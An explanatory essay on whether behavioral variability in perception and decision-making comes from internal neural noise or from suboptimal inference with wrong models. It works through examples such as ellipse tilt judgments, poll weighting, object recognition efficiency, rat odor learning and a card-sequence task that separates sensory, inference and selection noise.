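# Suboptimal inference and internal noise as sources of behavioral variability

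## What behavioral variability is and what can cause it

Behavioral variability is the difference between responses on trials that an experimenter counts as the same. A person who sees one faint pattern twice may report that it leans left the first time and right the second. Beck, Ma and colleagues point out in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (2012) that monkeys following a moving dot with their eyes vary in where they look even when the dot repeats its path exactly. Most models in neuroscience and psychology attribute such differences to noise in the nervous system. A rival account holds that much of the variability comes from inference that follows fixed rules but relies on wrong assumptions or shortcuts. The choice between the two accounts also matters to anyone who infers people's values from their behavior, because that inference depends on how one explains their mistakes.

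### One trial, from pattern to response

Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, used one of the simplest tasks in the field. Thirty people each completed 500 trials. On each trial, they saw a single black ellipse for 67 milliseconds and reported whether it tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from vertical. Half the ellipses were long and thin, and half were rounder, which made their tilt harder to see.

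The tilts in that experiment varied continuously, but the arithmetic is easier with only two, so suppose that a coin toss on each trial picks either 5° to the right or 5° to the left. The visual system registers the ellipse's tilt as x, which equals the true tilt plus a random error that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Stengård and van den Berg estimated σ for each participant, and for one of them it was 5.5° with the rounder ellipses and 2.0° with the thin ones.

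The coin toss, the tilt and the noisy registration together make up the generative model, the process by which hidden states of the world produce the signals an observer receives. The observer has to work backwards, from x to the side that the coin picked. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do it:

P(right | x) = p(x | right) P(right) / [ p(x | right) P(right) + p(x | left) P(left) ]

P(right) is the prior, the probability of a right-leaning ellipse before anything appears, here one half. The likelihood, p(x | right), measures how readily a right-leaning ellipse would produce the value x. The result on the left-hand side is the posterior belief, the probability of "right" once x is in. With equal priors and two bell curves centered on +5° and −5°, the rule reduces to a statement about odds:

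P(right | x) / P(left | x) = exp(10x / σ²)

If a rounder ellipse leans 5° to the right and the participant registers x = 2°, the exponent is 20/30.25, or 0.66. The odds in favor of "right" are then a little under two to one, and the posterior belief in "right" is 66%. The same 2° from a thin ellipse would give odds of about 148 to one. In both cases the best response is "right", because it is more likely to be correct and a correct answer counts the same on either side.

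An ideal observer knows the true generative model and makes the best possible inference from the signals. Rahnev and Denison (2018) describe how researchers usually derive the best possible behavior mathematically and compare people's behavior with it. They report many cases in which people come close and many in which they fall short. In the two-tilt task, the ideal observer responds "right" whenever x is above zero, but it still makes mistakes. When σ is 5.5°, an ellipse that leans 5° right produces a negative x on 18% of trials, and the ideal observer then answers "left". When σ is 2.0°, this happens on fewer than 1% of trials. An error therefore doesn't prove that the inference was bad, and even the ideal observer's responses vary from trial to trial.

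An ideal observer's performance depends on what counts as its input. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, note that light is the observation for the retina, while the retina's output is the observation for the rest of the brain. Early ideal-observer models started from the number of photons and predicted much finer discrimination than people achieve (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Noise in Cognition*). The ideal observer in the example above starts from x, which already contains the sensory error, so that error doesn't make its inference suboptimal.

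### Three causes of variable responses

External noise is variation in the stimulus that is irrelevant to the task. Beck and colleagues use the term for both random specks that an experimenter adds to an image and what they call nuisance variables, which are all properties of the world that affect the signal but aren't what the observer wants to know. In the ellipse task, the position of the ellipse on the screen is a nuisance variable. When someone tries to judge which way a flock of birds is heading, the nuisance variable is each bird's small deviation from the common course.

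Internal noise is random variation that arises inside the nervous system, for example when a synapse releases its transmitter unreliably or when attention drifts. It can enter at any point in the trial above. Sensory noise affects the registration of x, inference noise affects the step from x to a belief, and selection noise affects the step from the belief to a button press. (Sanborn and colleagues call the last two computational noise and response noise.)

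Suboptimal inference is inference that loses available information, either because the observer's assumptions are wrong or because the computation is approximate. The assumptions make up the internal model, which is the observer's own version of the generative model and may not contain the same variables. Haefner and colleagues therefore use different symbols for the experimenter's stimulus and the hidden causes that the brain infers.

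As an example of a wrong internal model, suppose the participant with σ = 5.5° wrongly believes that four in five ellipses lean right. He applies Bayes' rule correctly, but his prior favors "right" by four to one, so he answers "right" unless x falls below about −4.2°. He therefore answers "right" on 44% of trials with left-leaning ellipses, compared with 18% for the ideal observer. His responses to right-leaning ellipses become more consistent, with about 5% errors, and his overall error rate rises from 18% to 24%. He adds no randomness of his own after registering x, so the same x always leads to the same answer.

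Some wrong assumptions don't affect responses. If the participant misjudged his own σ, his confidence would be off, but his responses would stay the same, because with equal priors they depend only on the sign of x. The same mistake would hurt his performance in a task where he had to weigh several observations of unequal reliability.

Inference can also be suboptimal because the computation is approximate, even when the internal model is correct. Beck and colleagues illustrate the problem of a wrong model with images of cars and the problem of approximate computation with smell. Nobody can write down the full generative model for images of cars, since cars come in countless shapes, and a person who had never heard of convertibles would not know how to interpret one. An odor scene is roughly the sum of its component odors, so its model is easy to state, but working out exactly which odors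 are present takes time that grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Mammals can recognize tens of thousands of odors, so even a brain with the right model would have to approximate.

One much-discussed shortcut is sampling, in which the observer draws a few guesses at random from the posterior belief and chooses the majority answer. With a 66% belief in "right", the observer answers "right" 66% of the time with one sample, 73% with three, and nearly always with a hundred or so. A sampling observer is both approximating and adding internal noise, so the categories overlap here. Other shortcuts are deterministic, such as replacing a curved function with a straight line, and Beck and colleagues have this kind in mind.

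It is often hard to tell from behavior whether people hold wrong beliefs or compute badly with correct ones. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, asked whether people fall short because their internal prior is imprecise or because they compute badly with an accurate one. In some studies, people predicting the next item in a sequence lean too heavily on the most recent items. They may wrongly believe that the statistics of the sequence keep changing, or they may know that the statistics are stable but find precise inference too demanding. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* develops the second explanation. In its simplest form, its model gradually discounts older items, which is also a good approximation to inference under the belief that the statistics keep changing.

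*Inferring sources of suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Shivkumar, Cappelloni and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar limitation of simple two-choice tasks, whose data cannot separate sensory noise from coarse computation. These data are usually summarized by a curve that plots the share of "right" responses against the tilt. The curve's position gives the bias and its slope gives the sensitivity. Sensory noise and coarse computation both flatten the slope. Stengård and van den Berg estimate the 5.5° used above from the slope of such a curve and call it sensory noise, but some of it could be imprecise inference.

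### "Random" depends on what is held fixed

Sanborn and colleagues write the usual model of a response as R = f(S) + ε, where S is the stimulus, f is a fixed rule, and ε is a random term that covers whatever the rule doesn't explain. The size of ε depends on how much detail S includes. In experiments where people estimate the number of dots on a screen, researchers often vary the size and position of the dots at random so that neither reveals the number, but both still influence people's estimates somewhat. If S contains only the number of dots, this influence ends up in ε and looks like noise. If S also contains size and position, f accounts for part of the influence.

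Behavior can also seem variable because of an unrecorded detail outside the stimulus. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016), people watched sequences of 2 to 16 tilted patterns and decided which of two or three categories each sequence came from. The order of the categories was random, but people slightly favored the one that had been correct on the previous trial. An analyst who didn't record trial order would have to count this systematic influence as noise.

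The table below shows four observers and two patterns, A and B. Both patterns lean left by the same amount but differ in a fine detail, such as the image's grain. Each pattern appears twice, and the display is clear enough for the ideal observer to get every trial right.

| Observer | A, first time | A, second time | B, first time | B, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | left | left | left | left |
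| Strong constant bias to the right | right | right | right | right |
| Input-dependent deterministic deviation | left | left | right | right |
| Random variability | left | right | right | left |

The constant bias produces errors but no variability. The observer in the third row misreads B every time because of its grain. This is a deterministic deviation, a departure from the ideal observer that recurs whenever the same input recurs (a constant bias is the special case in which the departure is the same for every input). Random variability is the variation in responses that remains when the same input is repeated. An experimenter who labels all four trials "leans left" cannot distinguish the third observer from the fourth, because both give two correct answers and two errors. They differ only in choice consistency, the share of repeated stimuli to which a person gives the same response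 both times, which is two out of two for the third observer and none out of two for the fourth. Real tests need many repeats, because someone who tossed a coin on each trial would be consistent on both patterns a quarter of the time.

"The same input" is an idealization. The number of photons that reach the eye from an unchanged screen varies from one showing to the next, which Sanborn and colleagues count as external noise. The observer also changes between showings, if only by having seen the pattern before.

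Deterministic deviations from ideal inference can also be distributed like noise, so a bell-shaped distribution of errors is poor evidence of randomness. Stengård and van den Berg simulated a harder version of their task, in which the observer looks for one target among four ellipses, and compared the ideal observer's evidence with that of observers who each had one flaw. Two of the flaws were random disturbances in the computation, and two were fixed wrong beliefs, one about how much the tilts vary and one about the observer's own sensory noise. Across a million simulated trials, the difference between flawed and ideal evidence roughly followed a bell curve in all four cases, though the curve was not always centered on zero.

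### The Boltzmann choice rule

People who study choices between goods, gambles or actions need a model of how a person gets from values to a choice, and the most common one puts all the randomness in that last step. Under the Boltzmann choice rule a person chooses option a with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

where the probabilities of all the options add up to one. The parameter β sets how reliably better options win. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time.

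If a correct answer earns one point, the 66% belief from the ellipse trial makes "right" worth 0.66 points on average and "left" 0.34, a gap of 0.32. With two options, the rule gives P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.32β)), which is 58% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 10. Under this rule, large mistakes are rarer than small ones, and any variability that the values don't explain is chance. The rule does not allow for a mistaken belief. Drugowitsch and colleagues observe that studies of reward-guided learning often explain suboptimal choices this way, as randomness in selecting a response, although the design of those studies makes it impossible to separate such randomness from errors in the inference before it.

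Beck and colleagues argue that on complex tasks, most behavioral variability comes from suboptimal inference and little comes from internal noise. Drugowitsch and colleagues also attribute most of people's shortfall from optimal performance to inference, but they conclude that two-thirds of this inference shortfall is random imprecision and that only the remaining third could be systematic error.

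The answer matters to a preference learner, an algorithm that infers what someone values from their choices or actions. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, point out that behavior can be optimal given a person's own beliefs and still look suboptimal, or even pathological, to someone who judges it by the true structure of the environment. The participant who thinks that four in five ellipses lean right is an example. He wants only points. Suppose that a preference learner is given his answers and the true tilts, and assumes that he also knows the tilts and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. He gets 44% of the left-leaning ellipses wrong and only 5% of the right-leaning ones, and no single β can produce both error rates if points are all he values. But if the learner can also include a liking for pressing the right-hand button, it can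 match both rates exactly, with β at about 1.6 and the pleasure of the button worth about 0.86 of a point, even though he has no such preference.

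## How inference with a wrong model makes behavior more variable

In a typical noise-based model of perceptual decisions, a population of noisy neurons encodes the stimulus, a single unit reads them out, and removing the noise makes performance perfect. Beck and colleagues, who published several such models, argue that the rule for reading out the signals usually matters more than the noise in them. A fixed but wrong rule can make an observer's responses vary far more than necessary, even though the rule adds no randomness.

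### Two polls and the wrong weights

A simple example is a politician who wants to know his approval rating. Every week, company A polls 900 people, company B polls 100, and each reports the percentage who approve. True approval stays at 60%. The politician has to combine the two reports into one estimate.

If the true approval rate is p, the result of a poll of n people has variance p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.6, company A's reports have a standard deviation of 1.63 percentage points and company B's have one of 4.90. Suppose the politician gives A's report the weight w and B's report the weight 1 − w. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

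variance of the estimate = w² × 0.24/900 + (1 − w)² × 0.24/100

The weights add up to one, so the estimate is right on average for any w, and only its spread depends on w. Setting the derivative of the spread to zero gives w = 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9, so each company should count in proportion to the number of people it asked. The table compares this weight with others. Its last column gives the size of a single poll that would be equally precise.

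| Weight on company A | Variance (squared points) | Standard deviation (points) | Excess share of variance | Equivalent single poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (optimal) | 2.40 | 1.55 | 0% | 1,000 people |
| 0.8 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 10% | 900 people |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 6.67 | 2.58 | 64% | 360 people |
| 0.1 (weights swapped) | 19.47 | 4.41 | 88% | 123 people |

A politician who wrongly assumes that both companies ask the same number of people will take the plain average. His estimates then have a standard deviation of 2.58 points, and 64% of their variance is in excess of what the optimal weights would give. He would do better using company A's report alone. His rule is deterministic, so reports of 61% from A and 52% from B always give him 56.5% (the optimal weights would give 60.1%). All the randomness comes from the polls, but the rule determines how much it affects his estimate.

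The excess variance can also be written as a product:

excess = (w − 0.9)² × (variance of A's reports + variance of B's reports)

For the plain average, the excess is 0.16 × 26.67, or 4.27 squared points. It would be zero if either factor were zero, so assigning it to one cause is somewhat arbitrary. Beck and colleagues attribute the extra variability to suboptimal inference in the sense that correct weights would remove it, which here means removing 64% of the variance. But perfectly precise polls would remove all of the variance, and polls ten times as large would reduce the variance of the plain average to 0.67, well below what the correct weights achieve with the original polls.

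The same arithmetic applies when someone locates an object by sight and sound. If the sound is less precise than the sight but they give both equal weight, their estimates will vary more than they have to.

A wrong rule is certain to increase the spread of estimates only if they are still right on average. A politician who ignores the polls and always answers 55% shows no variability, but he is wrong by five points every week. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* therefore separates variability from bias, which an incorrect model of the world can cause, and divides variability into intrinsic noise and oversensitivity to particular observations. A wrong model can add variability, bias or both, depending on what is wrong with it. The politician who takes the plain average is oversensitive to company B, while the participant in the ellipse task who had the wrong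 prior was mainly biased.

### A filter for the wrong pattern

In the polling example, the variation comes from outside the observer, but Beck and colleagues also simulated a case in which it comes from inside. The stimulus is a patch of blurred stripes that tilts 5° to one side or the other, and a small random error on every pixel represents noise in the eye's receptors. Each of two artificial units classifies the tilt by multiplying the image, pixel by pixel, by a stored template called a filter and adding up the products. One unit has the best filter for these patches. The other has the best filter for patches whose stripes are half as wide, so it relies on a wrong model of the stimulus.

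Beck and colleagues presented the same patch 100 times with fresh pixel noise and scaled each unit's responses to average one. The standard deviation was 54 times as large for the unit with the wrong filter as for the other unit. They conclude that more than 98% of the variability comes from the wrong filter. That percentage compares standard deviations (1 − 1/54 is 98.1%). Shares of variability usually compare variances, which puts the excess at 99.97%. The choice of measure matters when comparing examples, because the excess for the plain average of the polls is 64% of the variance but only 40% of the standard deviation.

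The factor of 54 comes from the scaling. Two filters of equal strength let through the same amount of pixel noise if the noise is independent across pixels. But the narrow stripes of the wrong filter coincide with the bright parts of the patch almost as often as with the dark parts, so the products of filter and patch values nearly cancel, and the patch produces only 1/54 of the response it should. Scaling the filter up so that the average response is one also multiplies the noise by 54.

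This is a drastic mismatch, since a slightly worse filter would carry no information about the tilt at all. Beck and colleagues also varied the filter's wavelength and found that the loss of information rose steeply as soon as the wavelength departed from that of the patch. They acknowledge that the share of variability due to wrong inference depends on how severe the error is. The simulation cannot establish how large the mismatch is in a real visual system.

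Whether the amplified noise shows up in behavior depends on how much noise there was to begin with. Suppose the responses of the unit with the right filter have a standard deviation of 0.02 around their average of one, and an observer reports the tilt according to the sign of the response. With the right filter, the observer would practically never make a mistake. With the wrong one, the standard deviation would be 1.08, and the observer would misreport 18% of the patches. If the original noise were a quarter as large, the wrong filter would cause only about one error in 10,000 trials.

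The picture on the screen is the same on every trial of this simulation, but the answers vary. An experimenter would count this variation as random, although a better filter would remove nearly all of it. Repeating a stimulus therefore cannot by itself distinguish an observer with a lot of internal noise from one with a little noise and a bad filter.

### Errors without internal noise

In both examples so far, removing the noise would eliminate the variability. But a wrong model can also produce errors without any internal noise, as handwritten digit recognition shows.

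An image of N pixels is a point in a space with N dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. Rotating a handwritten 2 a little moves the point a little, so all the rotated versions of that 2 form a smooth curve, and the rotated versions of a 3 form another. An ideal observer would know both curves, but they are hard to learn because they bend and wind around each other. A common shortcut replaces each curve with a straight line that touches it at a familiar example. An observer using this shortcut assigns a new image to whichever line is closer. This works for digits near the familiar example, but a strongly rotated 2 can be closer to the line for 3.

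In a version with invented numbers, each image has just two features, the rotation x in degrees and a second feature y. For a 2, y equals (x/20)², and for a 3, it equals 1 + (x/20)². An observer who knows these curves can use x and y to tell the digits apart without error. An observer who uses straight lines takes y to be 0 for every 2 and 1 for every 3, and answers "3" whenever y is above one half. He correctly identifies a 2 rotated by 10°, where y is 0.25, but mistakes one rotated by 20°, where y is 1, for a 3. If the rotations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10°, he misreads 16% of the 2s.

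These errors are deterministic, and they look like variability only if the experimenter doesn't record the angle. The errors for the noisy patches would still look variable even with a complete record of the stimulus, because they depend on what happened in the receptors.

### Why approximation may be unavoidable

Beck and colleagues think wrong inference is inevitable in complex tasks because observers either lack the full generative model, as with images of cars, or can't compute with it in time, as with smells.

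Smells are hard to identify because many mixtures can produce similar signals in a mammal's thousand or so types of smell receptor. To find the exact probability that coffee is present, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the mixtures that contain coffee. Each additional candidate odor doubles the number of possible mixtures, so 20 candidates give about a million mixtures and 40 give about a trillion. Some problems have a structure that allows shortcuts, but Beck and colleagues say that exact inference takes exponential time for most problems of interest.

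They add that machine learning researchers reached the same conclusion long ago. In 2012, image-recognition software was far worse than people, although most digital cameras had better optics than the human eye and more pixels than the retina has cones. Camera noise could not explain the gap, so the algorithm had to be what limited performance.

Beck and colleagues then infer that the brain's approximations are usually severe, and that the variability they cause grows with the complexity of the task. This step is weaker than the one before it. Intractability means that an observer can't compute the exact answer, but it doesn't determine how far his approximation is from that answer. A politician who puts a weight of 0.8 on company A instead of 0.9 is also using the wrong weights, but only 10% of his variance is excess. How much a particular approximation hurts performance is an empirical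 question, and Beck and colleagues cite one experiment on object recognition as evidence that the effect is large.

### How efficiently people recognize objects

Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, asked how much of the information in an image people use to recognize an object. The objects were a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid, each drawn from eight viewpoints. On each trial, one of the 32 images appeared for a second under random specks of brightness, and the observer pressed one of four buttons to name the object. The experimenters varied the contrast to find the level at which the observer was right 79% of the time.

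They then found the corresponding contrast for an ideal observer, a program that knew all 32 images and the statistics of the noise. For each object, it calculated how likely the noisy picture was under each of the eight views, added up the results, and chose the object with the highest total. The efficiency of a human observer is

efficiency = (ideal observer's threshold contrast / human threshold contrast)²

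An efficiency of 10% means that an ideal observer could match a person's performance using only a tenth of the available samples of the image. The politician who takes the plain average has an efficiency of 36%, because his estimate is as precise as an optimal estimate from 360 of the 1,000 respondents.

People's efficiency at recognizing objects ranged from 2.6% to 8.4%, so they needed roughly three to six times as much contrast as the ideal observer. Efficiency was highest for small silhouettes and lowest for line drawings, which gave the ideal observer the most information.

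The experiment also tested whether internal noise could explain these low efficiencies. Tjan and colleagues measured thresholds at three levels of external noise and plotted the energy of the image at threshold against the noise level. For the ideal observer, this plot is a straight line through the origin. A fixed amount of internal noise has the same effect as extra noise on the screen, so it shifts the line without changing its slope, whereas poor use of the image makes the line steeper. The human lines were much steeper than the ideal observer's, and efficiencies calculated from the slopes alone were almost the same as those calculated from the thresholds at the highest noise level (e.g. 3.7% and 3.3% for shaded objects). Tjan and colleagues concluded that internal white noise, which is equally strong at coarse and fine scales, could not account for the low efficiency.

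This conclusion doesn't rule out other kinds of noise. Tjan and colleagues mention internal noise that is stronger at some scales than at others, or a filter in the visual system with a similar effect. Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995), in *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low pass filtered objects*, tested one version of this idea by removing fine detail from the images. If people were inefficient because they couldn't use fine detail, removing it should have brought them closer to the ideal observer, but their efficiency did not improve.

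Internal noise that grows in proportion to the external noise is harder to exclude because it would make the line steeper, just as poor use of the image does. To produce an efficiency of 5% on its own, it would need 19 times the power of the noise on the screen, so it could be part of the explanation but is unlikely to be all of it.

Some of the lost efficiency seems to come from inference with a wrong model. The objects always appeared in the same place, and the ideal observer used that fact. When the small silhouettes could appear in any of 1,000 positions, the ideal observer needed twice as much energy to recognize them, while human thresholds stayed the same. People had apparently been treating the position as unknown, which is sensible for objects in the world but wrong for this experiment. This assumption accounts for a factor of two in the lost efficiency. Even without it, people would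 use only about 16% of the information in the small silhouettes.

Another shortcut is to choose the object with the single best-matching view instead of adding up all eight views. Tjan and colleagues simulated an observer that does this and found an efficiency of 95%. Approximate inference can therefore be nearly optimal, even in a task that Beck and colleagues count as complex.

Efficiency also doesn't always fall as tasks become more complex. It was 1.5% for detecting a large silhouette and 4.5% for recognizing it, although detection seems easier. Observers who had to pick one of 26 letters reached 12% to 16%, well above the figures for four objects. In *Object classification for human and ideal observers*, Liu, Knill and Kersten found efficiencies of up to 20% when people compared noisy views of a bent wire shape with one they had learned.

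Tjan and colleagues measured thresholds for object recognition, with two of the paper's authors as the only observers and a new arrangement of specks on each trial. Their data show that people lose most of the information in the image and that a fixed amount of white noise is not the reason. Beck and colleagues cite this work as an experimental finding that suboptimal inference causes a large fraction of the variability in object recognition. But the data don't show how often a person would give the same answer to exactly the same picture, so they can't separate a deterministic loss from a random one.

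### Rats that keep relearning a fixed rule

Better evidence that a wrong belief can look like noise comes from a later experiment with rats.

In *The impact of learning on perceptual decisions* (2020), Mendonça, Drugowitsch and colleagues trained four rats to sniff an odor and go left or right for water depending on what they smelled. In one task, the rats smelled one of two substances, diluted up to a thousandfold to make it harder to identify. In the other, they smelled a mixture of the two and had to report the larger component, which was hard when the proportions were close, such as 56 to 44.

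The rats sniffed for 112 milliseconds longer on the hardest dilutions than on the easiest, but only 31 milliseconds longer on the hardest mixtures. In the standard model of such decisions, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound, and errors come from the noise. This model could fit each task separately, but not both with the same parameters. With parameters fitted to the dilution task, it predicted far too few errors on the difficult mixtures.

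Mendonça and colleagues then assumed that the rats believed the rule linking odors to sides could change from trial to trial. An animal with this belief should adjust its rule after every outcome. In the model, the evidence is

e = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

where s₁ and s₂ are the signals from the two substances, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is a bias toward one side. The weights and the bias shift after each trial. The real rule never changed, so these adjustments only did harm.

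Changes in the weights would hurt performance on mixtures in particular, as a simplified example shows. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, a 56/44 mixture gives 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, which is correctly positive. If recent outcomes have moved the second weight to −1.3, the same mixture gives −0.012, and the rat goes to the wrong side. Sniffing for longer doesn't help, because the weighted evidence now favors that side. With the changed weight, an 80/20 mixture still gives 0.54, and a pure odor keeps its correct sign however weak it is.

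The model with learning fitted both tasks at once. It has ten parameters and the standard model has seven, so a better fit alone would be modest evidence for it. But it also correctly predicted how the rats' choices depended on earlier trials. Random fluctuations in the rats' decision rule would not produce this dependence. The 2015 talk abstract *What limits performance in decision making?* describes the same mechanism in rodents as suboptimal inference that can "masquerade as neural noise".

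The model shows how an animal can respond differently to the same odor because it has learned something between presentations. The model still includes sensory noise, so it doesn't show that noise is unimportant.

### How far the argument reaches

A deterministic rule always gives the same response to the same input, where the input includes the observer's memory of earlier trials. Wrong inference can therefore make responses to a repeated stimulus differ only if something else varies, such as the receptors' signals or what the observer has just learned. For the monkeys that followed a repeating dot, Beck and colleagues can say that a poor rule amplified the variation, but they still need a source for that variation.

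They think suboptimal inference is probably the main source of behavioral variability, especially in complex tasks, but their own examples are simulations and thought experiments. These show that the mechanism works and can have a large effect. Experiments are needed to measure how much it contributes in people and animals. In the category task of Drugowitsch and colleagues, most of the inference shortfall was random.

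Beck and colleagues also reinterpret several findings previously attributed to noise. Monkeys judging the direction of moving dots perform worse than the activity of their motion-sensitive neurons would allow, and an earlier model explained the gap by adding noise after those neurons. Later work suggested that the monkeys often stop collecting evidence before the trial ends. Because stopping early wastes information, Beck and colleagues predict that a model that includes early stopping will explain the gap without the added noise. Similarly, people become less certain of an object's position when they convert it from eye-centered to hand-centered coordinates, which could happen because the conversion is approximate rather than noisy. Noise remains a possible explanation in both cases.

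Suboptimal inference may also explain why some sense organs are so poor. The optics of the eye blur the image badly, and people locate their limbs much less precisely by feel than by sight. If the brain's model of the limbs is crude anyway, a more precise sense of limb position would improve movement very little. This is plausible, but better sense organs might also take too many resources to grow and maintain.

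One prediction by Beck and colleagues could distinguish the two accounts more directly. A well-known model of speed perception has a parameter for the imprecision of the observer's measurements, which researchers usually interpret as internal noise. Beck and colleagues propose estimating this parameter with moving dots and with moving striped patches that carry equal information about speed. The two estimates should be the same if the parameter reflects only internal noise, but the estimate for dots should be larger if it partly reflects wrong inference, because the brain's motion detectors probably suit stripes better.

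Beck and colleagues accept that the brain has some internal noise but treat it as minor, because large numbers of neurons represent most quantities and independent noise averages out across them. They accept that this averaging may fail in small nervous systems such as those of insects, where internal noise could matter as much as suboptimal inference. They also accept that randomness can be useful, and that the brain may actively generate it when an animal is learning a movement, exploring a new place or trying to confuse a predator.

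They also make an exception for sampling, which can add a lot of variability if the observer takes only a few samples from a posterior belief that is wide or split between several possibilities.

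## How internal noise enters at each stage of a decision

A single wrong answer doesn't show whether sensory, inference or selection noise caused it. Drugowitsch and colleagues separated the three by varying how much evidence people had to combine before they answered. Their task, which resembles a card game, is simple enough that researchers can predict how each kind of noise should affect people's answers.

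### How much one card is worth

Each card shows a striped pattern with some tilt θ from vertical, and the player has to name the deck that a sequence of cards came from. With two decks, the tilts in the pink deck scatter around +45° and those in the blue deck around −45°. The scatter is so wide that about a third of the pink deck's cards tilt toward the blue side. The log-likelihood of a card is the logarithm of how readily a given deck produces it. Apart from a constant, it is

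ℓ = κ cos(2(θ − μ))

where μ is the center of the deck and κ measures how closely the tilts cluster around it. The angle is doubled because a striped pattern looks the same after half a turn. With two decks, κ was 0.5. The log-likelihood is then 0.5 sin(2θ) for the pink deck and −0.5 sin(2θ) for the blue deck, and the difference between them is the card's evidence for pink:

evidence = sin(2θ)

This log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of the odds that the card provides. A card at +45° provides evidence of 1, or odds of about 2.7 to one in favor of pink. A card at +15° provides evidence of 0.5, and a vertical card provides none. The ideal observer adds up the evidence from all the cards and answers "pink" if the total is positive. It is right about 69% of the time with two cards and 92% with sixteen.

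### What each kind of noise does to the total

If L is the total evidence from n cards, the ideal observer and the three kinds of noise correspond to four equations:

- Ideal observer: L = Σ sin(2θₜ)
- Sensory noise: L = Σ sin(2(θₜ + εₜ))
- Inference noise: L = Σ [sin(2θₜ) + ηₜ]
- Selection noise: L = Σ sin(2θₜ) + ν

Here εₜ is an error in registering the tilt of card t, ηₜ is an error in interpreting that card or adding its evidence to the total, and ν is a single error at the moment of choice. Each follows a bell curve with mean zero.

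The variances of independent errors add, so n cards with one inference error each produce n times the variance of a single error. Sensory noise also grows with the number of cards because each card adds a new perceptual error. Selection noise enters only once, so it adds the same variance regardless of the number of cards. If each source adds one unit of variance after four cards, sensory and inference noise each add about four units after sixteen cards, while selection noise still adds one.

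Drugowitsch and colleagues tested two versions of inference noise. In the first, each card's evidence is noisy, as in the equation above. In the second, noise enters only when a new card's evidence is added to the running total, so n cards produce n − 1 errors. The second version fitted people's choices better, although the two are hard to tell apart except on short sequences.

Selection noise follows the Boltzmann choice rule, applied to the logarithm of a belief instead of to points. With β = 1, it is the same as answering from a single sample of the belief, and it is practically equivalent to adding an error ν with a standard deviation of about 1.8 to the total. Noise in the belief held before the first card would have the same effect, as long as the person weights all the cards equally.

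Under all three kinds of noise, people should make fewer mistakes on longer sequences, but for different reasons. The expected evidence grows in proportion to n, so a fixed amount of selection noise soon becomes negligible. The standard deviation of inference noise grows with the square root of n, as does the scatter of the cards themselves. A person with inference noise therefore performs roughly like an ideal observer who has seen only a fixed fraction of the cards.

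Sensory and inference noise both grow with sequence length, but experimenters can still tell them apart, especially with three decks. Misperceiving a card shifts the evidence for several decks together, whereas inference noise affects each deck independently. The three decks are centered on +60°, 0° and −60°, and κ is 0.7. If someone sees a vertical card as tilted by +5°, the log-likelihood of the +60° deck rises from −0.35 to −0.24, and that of the −60° deck falls from −0.35 to −0.45.

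### Experiment 1: variability grows with the number of cards

The first experiment had 25 participants, and the analysis excluded three who had based their answers on the last card alone. About three cards appeared per second, each for a tenth of a second, with high contrast and no added specks. After each answer, a change of color showed which deck was correct.

People's answers scattered around those of the ideal observer, and the variance of this scatter grew almost linearly with the number of cards, so selection noise cannot be the only source. Sensory noise could explain the growth only if people were very bad at seeing tilt. The fitted discrimination threshold, the difference in tilt that a person judges correctly 75% of the time, was 19.0° with two decks and 23.4° with three. Published thresholds for similar patterns are about a tenth as large. The two estimates also differed significantly,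 although the number of decks should not affect how well someone sees a tilt.

The model with inference noise explained the choices best in both versions of the game. Its Bayes factor against each alternative, which measures how much better it accounts for the data, was above 10¹². The amount of inference noise was also a stable trait. Estimates from the first and second halves of the experiment were similar and correlated across participants at 0.67.

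### Experiment 2: measuring sensory noise directly

The second experiment measured how well people saw the cards. Seventeen new participants (after three exclusions) played the two-deck game, but on a random half of the trials, a tone played with the last card to signal that they should classify only that card. The card was tilted 1°, 2°, 4° or 8° from the horizontal or vertical boundary between the decks, so participants were likely to make mistakes even though they didn't have to combine evidence across cards.

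The threshold on these trials was 2.4°. On the ordinary trials, a model with only sensory noise needed a threshold of 21.0°. The two estimates were unrelated across participants, so people who saw tilts more precisely did not appear less noisy when they combined cards.

The evidence formula shows why such a small sensory error matters little. A threshold of 2.4° corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of about 2.5°. An error of this size moves the evidence from 0.34 to 0.42 for a card at 10°, but only from 1 to 0.996 for a card at 45°, because the sine curve is flat at its peak. Averaged over the cards in the decks, sensory noise adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per card. A threshold of 21.0° would be equivalent to an error of about 0.63, with a hundred times the variance. With sixteen cards, the smaller error would lower the ideal observer's accuracy by a fraction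 of a percentage point, while the larger one would lower it from 92% to about 85%.

The direct measurement may somewhat overestimate how precisely people saw the cards, because the last card had no successor to interfere with it and the tone drew attention to it. People also tend to judge tilts more finely near the vertical and horizontal than in between. But errors at in-between tilts matter less because the sine curve is flat there, and people would have to see the other cards almost nine times as coarsely as the last one to explain their performance.

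### How much the inference stage accounts for

Drugowitsch and colleagues then fitted a model with all three kinds of noise to the two-deck data. The upper half of the table shows how the model divides the excess variability, meaning the variance of people's choices around the ideal observer's. The lower half shows how often a simulated player with only one kind of noise disagrees with the ideal observer.

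| | Sensory | Inference | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of excess variability, experiment 1 | 5.8% | 88.7% | 5.5% |
| Share of excess variability, experiment 2 | 1.1% | 96.1% | 3.2% |
| Suboptimal choices, experiment 1 | 2% | 13% | 3% |
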